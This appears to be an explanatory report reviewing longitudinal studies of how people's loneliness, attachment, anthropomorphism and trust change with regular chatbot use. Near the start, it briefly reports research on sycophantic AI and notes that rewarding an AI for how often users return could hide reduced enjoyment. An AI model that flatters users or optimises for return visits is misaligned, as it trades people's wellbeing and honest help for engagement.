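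After a month, people in the trial still found the warm AIs more engaging, so the trial doesn't show that they would eventually prefer a cold one. A developer who waited until the twentieth conversation to ask would still find a preference for warmth, but a weaker one. If the gap had kept closing at the same rate, it would have vanished after about 11 more sessions, but trends like this often level off. First impressions exaggerate the lasting benefit of warmth, and its possible drawbacks appear only later, or in things that developers don't ask about.

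Something similar may happen with flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues report five experiments with 3,075 people, one lasting three weeks. Sycophantic AI gave people emotional support immediately, but over time it changed how they approached their closest relationships. A rating taken after the first chat would measure only the immediate support.

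Collecting feedback over months would help only if developers chose the right feedback. If a company rewarded its AI for how often people came back, users who wanted the AI more while enjoying it less would look satisfied. The company would need to ask returning users whether the conversations still help them and how the rest of their lives are going.

Kirk and colleagues are somewhat optimistic because people warmed to the colder AIs. But the participants were paid to stay long enough for that to happen. Outside the study, someone who finds an assistant cold on the first day can switch to a friendlier one, and companies know this. Companies could also let people set the personality themselves, as OpenAI now does with ChatGPT. But a user who does this on the first day is still relying on a first impression, so the setting will help most if people are prompted to reconsider it after a few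 weeks.

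## What do other controlled studies of regular chatbot use show?

Every group in the four-week trial of warmer and colder AIs used a chatbot. Other researchers have compared talking to a chatbot with playing word games, keeping a diary, texting a stranger or carrying on as normal. One team varied whether the chatbot spoke or typed. These studies lasted one to five weeks, and their results seem to conflict at first. Attachment rose in one study and loneliness in another, while two found no significant effect of the assigned condition.

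### Speaking or typing to ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether giving a chatbot a voice, which makes it more human-like, also changes how people fare. The researchers, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI, had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT and answered questions about loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

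The paper's two versions report different results for voice. In the first, from March 2025, people who spoke to ChatGPT seemed less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, if they used it lightly. The advantage shrank among heavier users, especially those with the neutral voice. In the revised version, from October 2025, the researchers found no significant effects of the assigned voice or conversation type.

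The first result is hard to interpret because it depends on how long people talked, which they chose for themselves, and a voice may affect who talks for a long time. Suppose 100 people type to a chatbot and 100 speak to it. In each group, 50 are lonely and score 3 on a loneliness scale, the other 50 score 1, and the chatbot changes nobody's score. Everyone who types chats for ten minutes a day. Of those who speak, 25 lonely people like the voice and chat for an hour a day, while the other 75 chat for ten minutes.

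Both full groups average 2 on loneliness, and only a comparison of the full groups keeps the protection that random assignment gives. Those 75 light users average about 1.7, compared with 2 for the people who type, so the voice appears to reduce loneliness. The heavy users average 3, so the benefit appears to vanish with heavy use.

In the trial, people who chose to use ChatGPT more were lonelier, saw less of other people, and showed more dependence and problematic use, whichever version they had. This was the trial's clearest pattern, but the associations were small. Long conversations may make people lonelier, or lonely people may have more time and reason to chat. Adjusting for loneliness at the start only partly separates these explanations, because someone whose marriage breaks down in the second week may both chat more and feel lonelier by the fourth.

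Across all the groups, average loneliness fell slightly over the month, and so did time spent with other people. Every participant used a chatbot, so either change might have happened anyway.

### What ChatGPT's own records add

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trial, so the two papers describe one experiment. Phang and colleagues analyse the trial's 31,857 conversations, a little over one per person per day. They also analyse more than 3 million conversations and 4,076 survey responses from ordinary ChatGPT users.

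OpenAI had a language model answer set questions about each conversation, such as whether ChatGPT had called the user by a pet name, so no employee had to read it. The main analysis covered spoken conversations from a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode and from heavy users, meaning anyone who had been among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. Most people's conversations were neutral or practical. The heavy users' conversations contained more signs of emotion, and a small number of people produced a disproportionate share of them.

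In the survey, heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority did in either group. Heavy users were also slightly more distressed by changes to its voice or personality. As in the British survey of smart-speaker owners, people answered only once, so their answers can't show whether they had become closer to ChatGPT.

In a separate check of almost 400,000 conversations, most signs of emotion appeared three to ten times as often in speech as in text. The people in these conversations had chosen speech themselves, so a voice may draw people into emotional conversation, or people who want that kind of conversation may choose speech. When researchers assigned the voice at random, it had no significant effect on loneliness or dependence. Both results could be right, because loneliness and dependence are different outcomes from signs of emotion in a transcript.

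In the same check, signs of emotion were slightly less common in Advanced Voice Mode than in the older, clumsier voice mode. Phang and colleagues suggest that people may not yet have got used to the new mode. If so, this is a faint hint that emotional use grows as a system becomes familiar, but the two modes may also have attracted different people.

The researchers followed about 6,000 of the heavy users for three months to see how their use changed. Their main findings are about which people use ChatGPT emotionally, and don't include a general rise or fall in use over that period. Any average trend in this group could also be misleading, because people joined it on an unusually heavy day. A man who normally talks to ChatGPT for 20 minutes, but once talked for four hours on a long drive, would enter the group on the day of the drive. His use would then seem to drop sharply, although his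 habits had not changed. Across the group, such returns to normal could look like fading use or hide real growth.

### Three weeks with Replika or word games

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Princeton psychologists Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano randomly assigned 183 people either to text with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants sent in screenshots as proof. The analysis covers the 155 who finished, 78 with Replika and 77 with the games.

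The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. However, a trial with groups of this size will often miss differences smaller than about 0.45 standard deviations, so a large average effect is unlikely but a small one is still quite possible.

The groups differed significantly in only one way. On days 7 and 14, people who used Replika expressed more desire for company and support than people who played the games (about 1.9 against 1.5 on a five-point scale). The difference was no longer significant by day 21. Talking to Replika may have reminded people, more than the games did, that they wanted someone to talk to.

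Guingrich and Graziano also measured anthropomorphism on days 7, 14 and 21, asking participants, for example, whether Replika could feel pain or was conscious of the user. They did not test whether the average rose or fell, so the trial can't show whether people in general came to see Replika as more human. People who wanted company more on the first day tended to anthropomorphize Replika more at all three dates, with correlations of 0.34, 0.45 and 0.38.

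Loneliness on the first day made no such difference (a correlation of 0.03). The researchers suggest that lonely people don't always want company, which the other measure assessed directly.

They then tested a chain of influence in which people who want company see more humanity in the chatbot, and this makes the chatbot affect their relationships more. A mediation model estimates each link in such a chain and multiplies them:

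indirect effect = (desire for company → anthropomorphism) × (anthropomorphism → reported impact) = 0.54 × 0.30 ≈ 0.16

The estimated direct link between desire for company and reported impact was 0.13, which was not statistically significant. The total link was 0.29, so anthropomorphism accounted for a little over half of it. "Impact" means how far people's ratings of the chatbot's effect on their social lives were from neutral, whether harmful or helpful. People who saw Replika as more human mostly rated it as more helpful.

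This is much weaker evidence than the comparison between Replika and word games. The study randomly assigned people to use Replika, but it could not randomly assign who wanted company or who saw Replika as human. Someone in a good mood might rate both the chatbot's mind and its helpfulness generously, without either belief causing the other. People may also have credited Replika with more of a mind because they found it helpful.

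The researchers asked the word-game group the same questions about the games, and the link between anthropomorphism and reported impact was just as strong (0.31). Believing that Wordle has a mind is unlikely to change how people get on with their families, so part of the link probably comes from people who give high ratings to everything. This can't explain the whole link, because the correlation between anthropomorphism and reported helpfulness rose from 0.61 to 0.71 for Replika between the first week and the third, but fell from 0.35 to 0.16 for the games.

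People who saw Replika as more human said it had affected their relationships, but they scored no better or worse on the separate questionnaire about social health. A stronger test of the chain would be to randomly assign people to more and less human-like versions of Replika.

The researchers also checked who carried on without being paid. Four weeks after the trial, 65 people from each group answered a final survey. Of the Replika users, who had talked to it almost daily for three weeks, only 14 had used it since the trial ended, and six were still using it. Among the word-game players, 40 had carried on and 26 were still playing, though some may have enjoyed these games before the study began. People who download Replika because they want a companion may well respond differently.

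### Asking people to get close to an AI

Attachment grew much more in Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*. The study followed 149 people for five weeks. Sixty used the internet and AI as they normally would, and the other 89 received an account with ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Google Gemini or Pi, a chatbot with a friendly manner. The researchers asked this active group to spend at least ten minutes a day on social and emotional conversations. The conversations could be about stress, health or awkward social situations, but the researchers also suggested trying to build a friendship or deep emotional relationship with the AI.

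Attachment rose by 61% in the active group and 28% in the comparison group, a difference of 33 percentage points, with a wide plausible range of 2 to 64. The AI's perceived empathy rose 26 points more in the active group (plausible range 11 to 41). These percentages are relative to where people started, so on the five-point attachment scale a move from 1 to 2 counts as a 100% rise and a move from 4 to 5 as 25%. Average agreement with feeling attached was still 2.6, below the neutral point of 3.

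Some people had strong reactions that the average does not reflect. By the end, 36 of the 89 active users agreed that they felt attached, and one said of ChatGPT, "I cried saying goodbye to them on Monday night". But 21 of the 45 people whose attachment had increased disagreed that they had developed an emotional attachment. Those 21 may have meant something closer to attachment to a useful tool.

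The comparison group completed similar surveys over the same five weeks, which helps to rule out news about AI, the time of year or practice with the questions as the only reasons attachment rose. The comparison can't separate the effect of emotional conversation from the effect of using AI more, since the active group did both. It also can't remove the influence of the instructions, because people asked to befriend an AI may report a friendship partly because they think the researchers expect one.

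The groups also differed in what they rated. Active users rated the AI that the researchers had assigned them, while the comparison group rated AI agents in general. Somebody can easily grow fond of one chatbot without growing fond of chatbots in general. The active group also began less satisfied with AI (3.4 against 3.7 out of 5), so its ratings had more room to rise. About a quarter of participants dropped out, and the researchers offered no extra pay for finishing, so people who disliked the conversations had little reason to stay.

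Chandra and colleagues describe a continuous rise in the active group's attachment. But after adjusting for people's starting answers, they found no significant change over time in the gap between the groups on any measure. Much of the difference may therefore have appeared early and then persisted, though the study was too small to be sure.

An early jump would also explain an apparent conflict with the British trial, where people felt less understood by the AI each week. Its researchers first asked about understanding after five conversations, whereas Chandra and colleagues first asked before the social conversations had begun, when many people had low expectations. Of the 59 active users who found the AI more empathic over time and whose expectations it met or exceeded, 22 had expected little or no emotional intelligence. People may be pleasantly surprised in the first few days and then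 slowly lose that feeling. The British trial would then have started measuring too late to detect the rise that Chandra and colleagues found.

Dependence did not rise more in the active group than in the comparison group (a difference of −0.7 points, with a plausible range from −12 to 10). The active users, whom researchers had encouraged to befriend an AI, became more comfortable asking AI for help with stress and health, but no more comfortable seeking companionship from it.

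*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) reports a follow-up survey of 114 of the participants a year later. People who had stronger practical or social motives for using AI at the end of the experiment reported more problematic use. The researchers hadn't measured problematic use before the follow-up, so they can't say how much it had grown.

### Loneliness in the trials of 2026

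*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) describes a 28-day trial of 12,365 people in France. The half randomly assigned to have daily personal conversations with any AI tool they liked reported more loneliness and depressive feelings, and ate more dinners alone.

The researchers compared everyone they had told to chat with everyone they had not, whether or not people followed the instruction. This preserves the benefit of random assignment, so the instruction very probably caused the differences, though it is less certain that the AI did. The trial's plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), suggested that daily conversations about personal concerns might encourage people to brood on them. Writing about the same concerns in a notebook might do that too, but no group in the trial did so. The plan's other explanation for harm was that AI would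 take the place of people, which fits the solitary dinners. In Osmonbekov's *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (2026), Fréget combined the two ideas, suggesting that prolonged brooding could leave someone less inclined to go out or call a friend.

UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a Canadian trial in which researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily activities for two weeks: texting another student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend", or writing a one-sentence journal entry. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. The human partners had an advantage because two new students at the same university can meet in person.

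*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (*Journal of Consumer Research*, 2026) found that people who used an AI companion over one week felt less lonely after each session. This is compatible with the French and Canadian results, because a person may feel better for an hour after every conversation and still be lonelier at the end of the month.

### Why the results differ

The table sets out the main results. It leaves out ChatGPT's platform data, which did not come from an experiment.

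| Study | System | Length | Outcome | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | ChatGPT by text or voice | 4 weeks | Loneliness, social contact, dependence | No significant effect of voice or topic; heavier users fared worse |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika, compared with word games | 3 weeks | Loneliness, social health | No significant difference |
| Chandra and colleagues | Four assistants, compared with usual AI use | 5 weeks | Attachment, perceived empathy | Both rose more |
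| Chandra and colleagues | Four assistants, compared with usual AI use | 5 weeks | Dependence | No significant difference |
| Fréget and colleagues | Any AI tool, compared with usual habits | 4 weeks | Loneliness, life satisfaction | Loneliness rose; satisfaction fell |
| UBC | Supportive chatbot, compared with a journal or a peer | 2 weeks | Loneliness | Same as journal; worse than peer |
| *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* | AI companion | 1 week | Loneliness right after use | Fell |

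Much of the conflict arises because the studies measure different outcomes. Attachment, loneliness and dependence can change separately. Someone can become fond of a chatbot without giving up friends for it, for example, and the only study in the table that found a rise in attachment did not find a rise in dependence. None of these results concerns whether people believed the chatbot's answers more over time.

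Sample size explains some of the remaining differences. The French researchers planned for about 8,000 people to finish, enough to detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. The Princeton trial could easily have missed an effect several times as large, so its null result on loneliness doesn't contradict the French result.

Instructions probably affect how attached people become to a chatbot. Chandra and colleagues suggested that participants befriend the AI and found growing attachment. Guingrich and Graziano let people talk to Replika about whatever they liked, and few kept using it. Replika is designed for companionship and ChatGPT is not, so if the product mattered most, Replika users should have become more attached. But the two teams measured attachment so differently that this comparison is only suggestive. A trial could test the effect of instructions by giving everyone the same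 chatbot and asking a random half to try to befriend it.

The studies also recruited different kinds of people. Chandra and colleagues sought out lonely people, and more than half of the active group reported a mental health condition. Most of that group had used AI less than once a week before the study, so they had more to learn about it than experienced users would. The Canadian students had just arrived at university, where it was unusually easy to make new friends. The heavy ChatGPT users in OpenAI's data had chosen the product and how much time to spend on it. In the Princeton trial, the 31 participants whose answers suggested poorer mental health, lower self-esteem or more loneliness did not report a greater social impact from Replika than the other 47, but groups that small could have revealed only a very large difference.

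## Over a year, do people see AI more as a person or more as a tool?

Between May 2023 and August 2024, Americans came to describe AI in more human terms. From September 2024 to July 2025, Americans who answered the same survey every two months increasingly called their AI a tool. Different teams ran the two studies, but both recruited through Prolific, so the source of participants probably doesn't explain the conflicting results.

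Shorter studies offer little evidence about changes over a year. In the four-week trial of warmer and colder AIs, people's views of their AI as a friend or a tool hardly changed after the first week. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) suggests that people who return to the same system every day may begin to treat it less like a tool and more like a social actor, but argues that this is very hard to study without following people over time.

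### Twelve thousand metaphors

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked a different group of about 1,000 people each month for the best metaphor for how AI works. They did this in 12 months of the 16-month period and kept 11,790 answers. The most common metaphors were a tool such as a calculator or a Swiss Army knife (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%) and an assistant (8%). The researchers asked for metaphors because people often struggle to put their views of AI into words, and may treat a computer socially without realising it.

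Over the study, the human-likeness of the metaphors rose by 34% and their warmth by 41%, while the competence they implied fell by 8%. These appear to be relative changes, so if 30% of metaphors had been human-like at the start, a 34% rise would bring the share to about 40%.

People came to compare AI more often to a teacher, friend or assistant, and less often to a computer, search engine or mirror. Comparisons to simple tools did not change significantly. Comparisons to a friend were still rare, at 2% of all the metaphors, and some were unflattering, such as one person's description of AI as a friend "you never had, but maybe never wanted".

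### How a language model scores a metaphor

Cheng and colleagues scored human-likeness with a method from an earlier paper, *AnthroScore* (2024). It uses a language model that predicts missing words. The researchers hide the word "AI" in a sentence and compare how likely the model is to fill the gap with "he" or "she" and how likely it is to fill it with "it":

score = log [(probability of "he" + probability of "she") ÷ probability of "it"]

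If the model gives "he" a probability of 0.45, "she" 0.15 and "it" 0.10 for "AI is a teacher", the human pronouns are together six times as likely as "it", so the score is log 6, or about 1.8. For "AI is a calculator", probabilities of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.80 would give a score of about −3.7. A score of zero means the human and non-human pronouns are equally likely.

The researchers then counted every metaphor that scored above zero as human-like and calculated the share of human-like metaphors for each month. This makes the result easy to read but treats a metaphor just above zero the same as one far above it. The average of the original scores also rose over time, so the trend doesn't depend on the cut-off.

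The score depends on the words people choose, so it may not match what they believe. "AI is like a librarian" would probably count as human-like and "AI is like a library" would not, though both could mean that AI finds information. A human-like description can also be negative, as when someone calls AI a thief.

To score warmth and competence, the researchers used another language model to turn each metaphor into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then measured how close that meaning was to words that people associate with warmth or coldness, and with competence or incompetence. Some individual scores were odd, such as "shoddy thief" scoring as warm and "a forever friend because they cant get up and leave" as cold. Random errors like these should mostly cancel out over thousands of answers.

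The fall in competence scores may also reflect word choice. "Computer" and "search engine" were among the comparisons that scored highest for competence, and both became rarer. A person who switches from "a powerful computer" to "a smart friend" may get a lower competence score even if they think AI has improved.

Part of the rise in human-likeness may come from changes in who took part. White people made up 74% of participants in May 2023 but 61% in April 2024, and people of colour gave more human-like metaphors. But this probably explains little of the trend. If 40% of people of colour and 30% of white people had used human-like metaphors throughout, the change in the sample would have raised the overall share from 32.6% to 33.9%, a relative increase of only 4%.

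Cheng and colleagues also measured trust, on a five-point scale. Other things being equal, people who gave the warmest metaphors trusted AI about 1.3 points more than those who gave the coldest. The difference was almost as large for competence, but only 0.24 points for human-likeness. Over the whole period, people's language shifted substantially towards describing AI as human-like, while trust rose by only about 0.16 points, after adjusting for demographics and how often people used AI.

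### Six surveys of the same people

The Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien, a research institute in Tübingen, Germany, ran the panel study, which began with 1,007 American adults who used conversational AI or were open to using it. About 76% were already users, according to *Data Descriptor for HMC Data Set* (Henestrosa, 2025).

In each survey, users named their favourite AI system, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Alexa, and said how they usually perceived it while using it. The questionnaire, Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien's *AI Trends_Wave2*, offered only two answers, "more like a tool" (an instrument or machine for getting things done) and "more like a social actor" ("some form of social being you can interact with"). People who chose "social actor" then picked a role for the AI, such as friend, colleague, servant, teacher or pet.

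Luther and Sarigül, in *From Tools to Companions?*, had predicted that more people would choose "social actor" over time, but fewer did. They reported this in a conference abstract, which doesn't say how large the drop was. It can't have involved a large part of the panel, because relatively few people saw AI as a social actor to begin with, as the institute notes in *Data for the HMC (Human Machine Communication) project*.

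A forced choice can also hide gradual change. If people rated their AI from 0 (entirely a tool) to 100 (entirely a social actor) and chose "social actor" whenever their rating was above 50, someone who moved from 55 to 45 would change their answer, but someone who moved from 40 to 10 would not. A small fall in "social actor" answers could therefore mean that people's views of their AI changed a lot or only a little.

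The abstract reports several other results:

- Loneliness at the start did not predict how people's views of the AI's role changed.
- People who saw the AI as a social actor rated it as more intelligent, but this link did not grow stronger over time.
- Whether people saw the AI as a tool or a social actor did not affect how close they felt to it.
- People's intention to use AI started high and declined, with a slight recovery, whichever role they gave it.

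If the closeness result is right, users can start calling their chatbot a tool without feeling less close to it, so the move towards "tool" is weak evidence that bonds are fading. But the "social actor" group was so small that the study may have missed a modest difference in closeness.

People became less keen to use AI even as the share of the panel who used it rose from 76% to almost 90%, a figure from a later version of Henestrosa's description. The newcomers may have been less enthusiastic than existing users and so lowered the average. Intentions that start near the top of a scale also have more room to fall than to rise.

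The journal article *Tool or social actor?* (Klein and Utz, 2026) used four of the same panel's surveys to study a different question: how credible active users found their AI. Within a single survey, seeing the AI as a tool or a social actor was linked to how much people enjoyed it and how intelligent they thought it was, and these were linked in turn to how credible they found it. A model that separates lasting differences between people from changes within each person did not support the same chain of influence over time. People who see their AI as a social actor may therefore judge it differently from other users, even if a change in one person's view does not lead to a later change in that person's judgement.

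### An assistant can also be a tool

The two studies may conflict partly because they classify the same opinion differently. The metaphor study would probably count "a capable assistant" as a human-like description of ChatGPT, because people usually call an assistant "he" or "she". In the panel, a person who sees ChatGPT that way might well choose "tool", because she uses it to get things done. Comparisons to assistants became more common, so some of the rise in human-likeness could come from people who would also have called AI a tool.

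People may also treat AI more socially than they say they do when asked directly. Glawatzki and Jung (2026) studied how communication and computer science students used ChatGPT. Most described it as a tool or an assistant, but their use suggested they also treated it as a partner, according to the University of Münster's *Qualitative Study on Usage Practices of ChatGPT published*. If metaphors capture this less deliberate view, they could become more human-like while people's direct answers move towards "tool".

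However, metaphors are only a partly implicit measure of how people see AI. People had time to think about their answers, and many explained them. One compared AI to a robot because it "processes information but has no feelings", which is a considered opinion. The student study also didn't follow anyone over time, so it shows that the two views can differ but not that they can move in opposite directions.

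### AI in general and one's own chatbot

Cheng and colleagues asked about AI in general, while users in the panel answered about one system they knew. Someone may think of their own chatbot as a spreadsheet helper and still expect AI to become something like a person. The Imagining the Digital Future Center surveyed 500 American users in January 2025 for *The increasingly human-like way people are engaging with language models*. Of these users, 40% thought that language models would probably develop their own identity and goals, and 38% thought that the models would form deep relationships with people.

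What people mean by "AI" may also have changed. When Americans hear the term, they now most commonly think of chatbots first, while about one in ten think of robots and science fiction, according to Pew Research Center's *Chatbots are most commonly top of mind when Americans think of AI* (2026). In early 2023, more people may have had in mind software that sorts data or recommends films, and so compared AI to a computer. By 2024, they may have been thinking of ChatGPT and compared it to an assistant, even if nobody's opinion of ChatGPT had changed. Pew's figures come from a single survey, so they can't show whether this happened.

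Researchers could easily test this explanation by asking half of a sample for a metaphor for "AI" and the other half for a metaphor for the chatbot they use most, then repeating the survey every few months. If the change was in the meaning of "AI", the metaphors should become more human-like only in the first group.

### Different years

The two studies don't overlap. The metaphor study began about six months after ChatGPT's release, when many people were still finding out what such systems could do. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), the share of American adults who had heard "a lot" about AI rose from 33% in 2023 to 40% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, and was 48% in 2026. Pew changed the question slightly for 2026, but awareness seems to have levelled off.

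People may therefore have become more likely to see conversational AI as human-like while it was new to the public, then less likely once it became ordinary. The panel's result would then reflect the later decline. Neither study can confirm this, because nobody asked the panel's question in 2023 and Cheng and colleagues stopped collecting metaphors in August 2024.

Both studies also ended before the assistants of 2026 came out. Pew Research Center found that in February 2026, one in ten American adults used chatbots for emotional support and fewer used them for companionship. This puts a rough upper limit on how many people use AI like a friend, but a single survey can't show whether the number is rising or whether those people think of the chatbot as a friend.

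### How a population and its users can move in opposite directions

Even if both teams had asked the same question in the same year, they could have found opposite trends. The metaphor study sampled the public, including people who had never used a chatbot, whereas the panel's question about a favourite AI went only to users. When many people are starting to use a technology, changes in the newest users' views can shift the public average in one direction while long-standing users' views move in the other.

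Suppose researchers ask 100 people, in two surveys a year apart, to rate how human-like AI seems from 0 to 100. People who don't use chatbots rate it 20. When they start using one, its conversation impresses them and their rating rises to 60. After a year of use, their rating drops to 50 as they come to see the chatbot more as a tool.

| Group | Number of people | Rating in the first survey | Rating in the second survey |
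|---|---|---|---|
| Already users at the first survey | 30 | 60 | 50 |
| Start using AI between the surveys | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Never use AI | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Everyone | 100 | 32 | 37 |

The average for everyone rises from 32 to 37, even though all 30 experienced users have moved towards "tool". A team that surveyed a new sample of the public each time would correctly report that people increasingly see AI as human-like, while a team that followed the experienced users would correctly report the opposite.

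A panel of all 100 people would show the average rising too, since the same people are in both surveys. In this example, the two teams get opposite results only because one studies the whole public and the other studies experienced users. The advantage of a panel is that it can separate the three groups and show that the newcomers caused the rise.

Use has grown enough for this to matter. The share of American adults who use chatbots rose from 33% to 49% in two years, according to Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026), which is close to the growth from 30 to 50 users in the example. But the average in the example rises by only 16%, about half the rise that Cheng and colleagues found. To match their rise of about 35%, people who don't use AI would have to give a rating of 6 instead of 20, which seems low for a group that may include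 many people who picture AI as a film robot. New users could therefore explain part of the rise in human-like metaphors, but probably not all of it.

The example also assumes that people see AI as more human when they start using it. Cheng and colleagues published no separate trends for new and experienced users, and recommend following the same people over time to find out how using AI changes their metaphors.

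### People who left the panel, and people who joined its users

The panel shrank from 1,007 people in the first survey to 768, 658, 611, 564 and finally 514. Ehrhardt's *From Creepiness to Delegation*, which analyzes trust and people's willingness to hand over decisions, gives 434 for the last survey, probably because it uses stricter inclusion rules. By either count, roughly half or more of the original participants were missing by the end.

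As in the year-long survey of Character.AI users, people leaving could have changed the averages even if no one changed their mind. Here, the share of "social actor" answers would have fallen if the people who gave them were more likely to leave.

Some evidence suggests that the people who left the study did not differ greatly from those who stayed. In every survey, about 76% of participants had used AI at the start, so users and non-users seem to have left at similar rates. Participants' average age rose by less than two years, and the balance of men and women hardly changed. But none of this shows whether people who saw AI as a social actor left faster than other users. Luther and Sarigül could check this by comparing the first answers of those who stayed and those who left.

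The researchers originally planned to invite only people who had answered the previous survey. From the fourth survey on, they instead invited everyone who had taken the first, partly because so few participants saw AI as a social actor. People who had skipped a survey could therefore return, which makes the later averages less comparable with the earlier ones.

New users could also lower the share of users who chose "social actor". As people in the panel took up AI, they began answering about a favourite system instead of AI in general. If most of them saw that system as a tool, the share would fall even if no experienced user had changed their answer. In the invented example, newcomers had the opposite effect because they saw AI as more human than experienced users did. Existing users could also name a different favourite each time, so someone who replaced Alexa with ChatGPT might change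 their answer because they were describing a different system.

Taking part may have influenced people's answers. Every two months they answered the same questions about AI's human-likeness, intelligence and role, along with 18 factual questions about how AI works. Being asked repeatedly whether ChatGPT is a social being may make someone more careful about saying yes. The people who supplied metaphors answered only once, so repeated questioning could not have influenced them.

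The panel's data could settle some of these questions. Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien's *Database API Reference* shows that the surveys also asked users to rate how human-like their AI seemed and how much human contact and warmth they felt when using it. These ratings can reveal gradual changes that a choice between two answers would miss. If the ratings fell among people who used the same AI throughout and answered all six surveys, the decline could not be explained by people leaving the panel, joining it or changing their favourite AI. To rule out the effect of repeated questioning, researchers would need to ask a new group of equally experienced users the same questions.

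## Does trust in a chatbot's answers rise or fall with use?

Whether someone sees ChatGPT as a tool or a friend doesn't necessarily show how much they trust its answers. Trust in a chatbot's answers is mostly cognitive trust. Researchers have tracked it in students, programmers and Snapchat users for between five days and ten months, and the results are mixed.

### Dutch students in ChatGPT's first year

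A researcher at Delft University of Technology surveyed students in the Netherlands twice in 2023, eight months apart. ChatGPT was still new, and all the students had used it in their studies. Of the 355 in the first survey, 222 completed the second and were still students. They rated how much they used ChatGPT, how much they trusted it, how capable they felt of using it and how creepy they found it. Creepiness here means the unease people can feel when a system imitates human emotions or intentions.

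| Average rating out of 7 | First survey | Eight months later |
|---|---|---|
| Use of ChatGPT | 3.67 | 3.05 |
| Trust | 3.84 | 3.08 |
| Feeling able to use it | 4.93 | 3.50 |
| Creepiness | 2.81 | 2.34 |

Students found ChatGPT less creepy in the second survey, which would fit with their getting used to its human-like manner. But they also trusted it less and used it less, so feeling more at ease with it was evidently not enough to raise their trust.

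Students whose trust fell furthest also tended to cut their use the most. A change in trust one standard deviation above average went with a change in use 0.39 standard deviations above average. Changes in use were much less closely linked to changes in how creepy students found ChatGPT (−0.14) and how able they felt to use it (0.12). The researcher suggests that unreliable answers or public debate may have reduced trust. But the study measured all these changes over the same eight months, so we can't tell which came first. A student whose university restricted ChatGPT, for example, may have stopped using it before coming to distrust it.

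Oddly, students who used ChatGPT more than others in the first survey tended to use it less than others in the second (a correlation of −0.25), whereas people's habits usually correlate positively over time. Early enthusiasts may have given it up, or the data may contain a mistake. If the researcher matched some students with the wrong answers, the averages would still have fallen, but the link between changes in trust and changes in use would be less certain.

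The early fall in ChatGPT use now looks temporary, since Tech Newsday reported that about half of American adults use chatbots. The Dutch students were also judging a much weaker ChatGPT than today's.

People may use a chatbot more without trusting it more, though. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), an ethnographic study of people who had made conversational AI part of their daily lives, found that they kept using it even when it was unreliable, because they felt that what it let them do outweighed its errors. The study presumably missed people who had already given it up because they found the errors intolerable.

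### What student programmers learned from a harder task

In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025) studied trust in GitHub Copilot, an assistant that writes and explains code. Its mistakes are often easy to detect because faulty code tends to fail when someone runs it. The researchers surveyed 71 computer science students in San Diego, about half of whom had never used Copilot, about their trust in it before and after an 80-minute lecture, and again after a ten-day project.

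In the lecture, the instructor explained how language models predict text, demonstrated Copilot's features and pointed out some of its mistakes. The students then tried it on a small task for about 13 minutes. For the project, each student used Copilot to add a feature to a program of about 23,500 lines. The feature needed only about 30 new lines, but students had to work out where to put them.

| Average agreement out of 5 | Before the lecture | After the lecture | After the project |
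|---|---|---|---|
| I can predict how Copilot will behave | 2.59 | 3.58 | 3.83 |
| Its output is as good as a highly competent person's | 2.73 | 2.86 | 3.14 |
| I prefer to use it for my tasks | 2.38 | 2.89 | 2.99 |
| I trust its output | 3.18 | 3.06 | 3.31 |
| I believe its output even when unsure that it is correct | 2.42 | 2.49 | 2.55 |
| Overall, I trust it | 2.96 | 3.08 | 3.15 |

Students' average trust in Copilot rose over the study. Their agreement that they could predict its behaviour rose by 1.24 points, but their willingness to believe output they were unsure about rose by only 0.13 and stayed below the neutral point of 3.

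Shah and colleagues also asked students directly whether their trust had changed. After the lecture, 49% said it had risen and 17% said it had fallen. After the project, 39% said it had risen, and the share who said it had fallen had more than doubled to 37%.

In between, the students had learned what Copilot couldn't do. Of the 26 whose trust fell during the project, 54% mentioned incorrect code, and the same share said Copilot needed a competent programmer to do part of the work. Almost a third said it couldn't find the right place in the program. One student, who had asked it many times, wrote, "I had to go and find it myself".

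Not every student who found that Copilot needed a competent programmer lost trust in it. Of the 28 students whose trust rose, 29% mentioned this need, but 57% mentioned code that Copilot had got right. Of the 17 whose trust stayed the same, 29% said it had performed as they expected. An error may therefore matter less to someone who expected it.

Every student attended the same lecture, so the study can't separate the effect of experience with Copilot from the instructor's influence. The instructor may have seemed to endorse Copilot just by teaching it. The researchers also measured what students said about trust, not which suggestions they accepted.

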